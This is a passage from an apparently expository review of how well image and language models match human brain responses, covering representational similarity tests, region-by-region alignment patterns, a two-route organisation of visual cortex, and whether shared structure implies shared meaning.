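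A model can pass the test because the data are too poor to reveal a difference. A dataset from two monkeys, for example, provides only one distance between brains. The result also depends on the measure. In Marcos-Manchón and colleagues' results, the image models with ridge regression had an RSA of 0.57 to 0.58 with brain embeddings, close to the 0.63 between people. On retrieval, the best of them reached 0.51, compared with 0.82 between people. Feather and colleagues accept that every measure defines its own test, and recommend the strictest kind of map that suits the scientific question. Passing therefore supports a claim only about the measure used, and passing with a flexible linear map shows little more than good prediction.

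### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues set a stricter standard by asking how a model relates to the whole visual system. They compared 47 image and video models with fMRI responses from ten people who had watched short videos. The training set had 1,000 videos, each shown three times, and the test set had 102, each shown ten times. For each brain region, they used the training videos to choose each model's best layer and the test videos to score it.

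With linear prediction, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between pairs of people in almost every brain region. Very different models did about equally well, including a video model trained to predict missing parts of its input, CLIP, and a model trained to recover three-dimensional structure. The models had more room to improve on RSA, so the researchers based their main analysis on it.

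They then compared each region of one person's brain with every visual region of another's. They call each region's characteristic list of scores its alignment pattern. An invented example for V1 shows why the pattern matters.

| Compared with another person's: | V1 | V2 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Layer from model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Layer from model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

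Both models score 0.9 on V1, so an ordinary benchmark ranks them equally. Model A's pattern correlates with the person's at nearly 1, while model B's correlates at about −0.7 because model B resembles V4 even more than V1.

In the real data, the patterns were very consistent across people and differed between regions. For some regions, they also resembled the pattern of physical connections measured in 1,065 other people. No model reproduced them as well as another brain did, and the models with the highest ordinary scores often had poor patterns. The V-JEPA 2 video models, which ranked highest overall, failed for most regions. Requiring both a good score and a good pattern ruled out most candidates that had seemed equally good.

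Höfling and colleagues illustrate the idea by noting that a good model of V1 should not predict higher areas equally well, because features become more complex along the visual pathway. Sexton and Love's finding that V1 activity can drive a network's late layers makes that intuition less certain. The test doesn't depend on this intuition, because its standard is the pattern in other people's brains. A more serious limit is that the test evaluates one layer at a time, so it can't show whether a whole network contains the right relations in a different form.

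The researchers distinguish between using a model to predict responses and treating it as an account of how the brain computes. Their results don't challenge the first use, but they count against the second for the models tested, at least until one reproduces the relations between regions as well as the responses within them.

### Two routes through the cortex

Agreement can also vary with the kind of model. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used RSA to compare 37 vision and language models with all eight NSD participants in 180 regions in each hemisphere. Vision models processed the photographs, and language models their captions. They also measured how similarly different people's brains arranged the photographs in each region.

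Beyond the early visual areas, people's arrangements agreed best along two routes. One runs along the underside of the brain, towards the middle, and responds to the layout of scenes. The other runs along the side and responds more to people, animals and social content. Vision models matched both routes. Language models mainly matched the side route, where they did better than vision models. Their correlations were near or below zero in early visual areas and on the scene route.

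Vision models matched the brain best in the regions where people's brain responses best matched one another. Across regions, one measure explained 94% of the variation in the other, though this figure doesn't measure how complete the agreement is. The result supports the view that image models capture much of what people's visual responses have in common. But part of the relation comes from data quality, because regions with a clean signal tend to score well on both comparisons.

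The difference between model types doesn't fit the idea that vision, language and the brain share a single representation. Huh and colleagues could reply that captions leave out most of a scene's layout, so a language model can't represent it. The results also depend on the kind of language model. This study used models that predict the next word, whereas earlier work found a match on the underside of the brain with models trained to recognise sentences of similar meaning. Even the match along the side may be fairly shallow. How well a language model's first layer matched the brain almost perfectly predicted how well its later layers did (correlation 0.97), which suggests that the words in the caption matter more than how the model combines them. Still, the difference between routes shows that a claim that brains and models agree should specify the brain region and the kind of model. The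 same regions stood out in the two other fMRI datasets, but the full division into two routes appeared only with pictures rich in scenes and social content.

### Does the same structure mean the same content?

Suppose a model passed all of these tests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure would still not establish that the two systems represent the same thing, because something must determine what each internal state is about. Philosophers call one version of this the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to dogs, and sometimes to foxes at dusk, the same pattern of responses would result whether the state represents "dog" and is occasionally wrong or represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is always right.

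The problem matters in practice for brain decoding. If every zebra in a dataset stands on a savannah, one system could respond to the stripes and the other to the grassland. Their embeddings would still match, and a simple map would retrieve zebra photographs correctly. In a real case of the same kind, Smith and colleagues' network that recognised digits by colour still worked when stitched to one that used shape.

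*The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a better version of the Platonic hypothesis would look at how a system uses its states in a task. The intervention with rotated word directions partly does this for artificial models, since it changes the model's output. Comparable evidence for human brains would have to come from changing brain activity. The hypothesis can also be read more modestly, as the claim that models converge on similar statistics of whatever generates their data, which leaves open what any state means.
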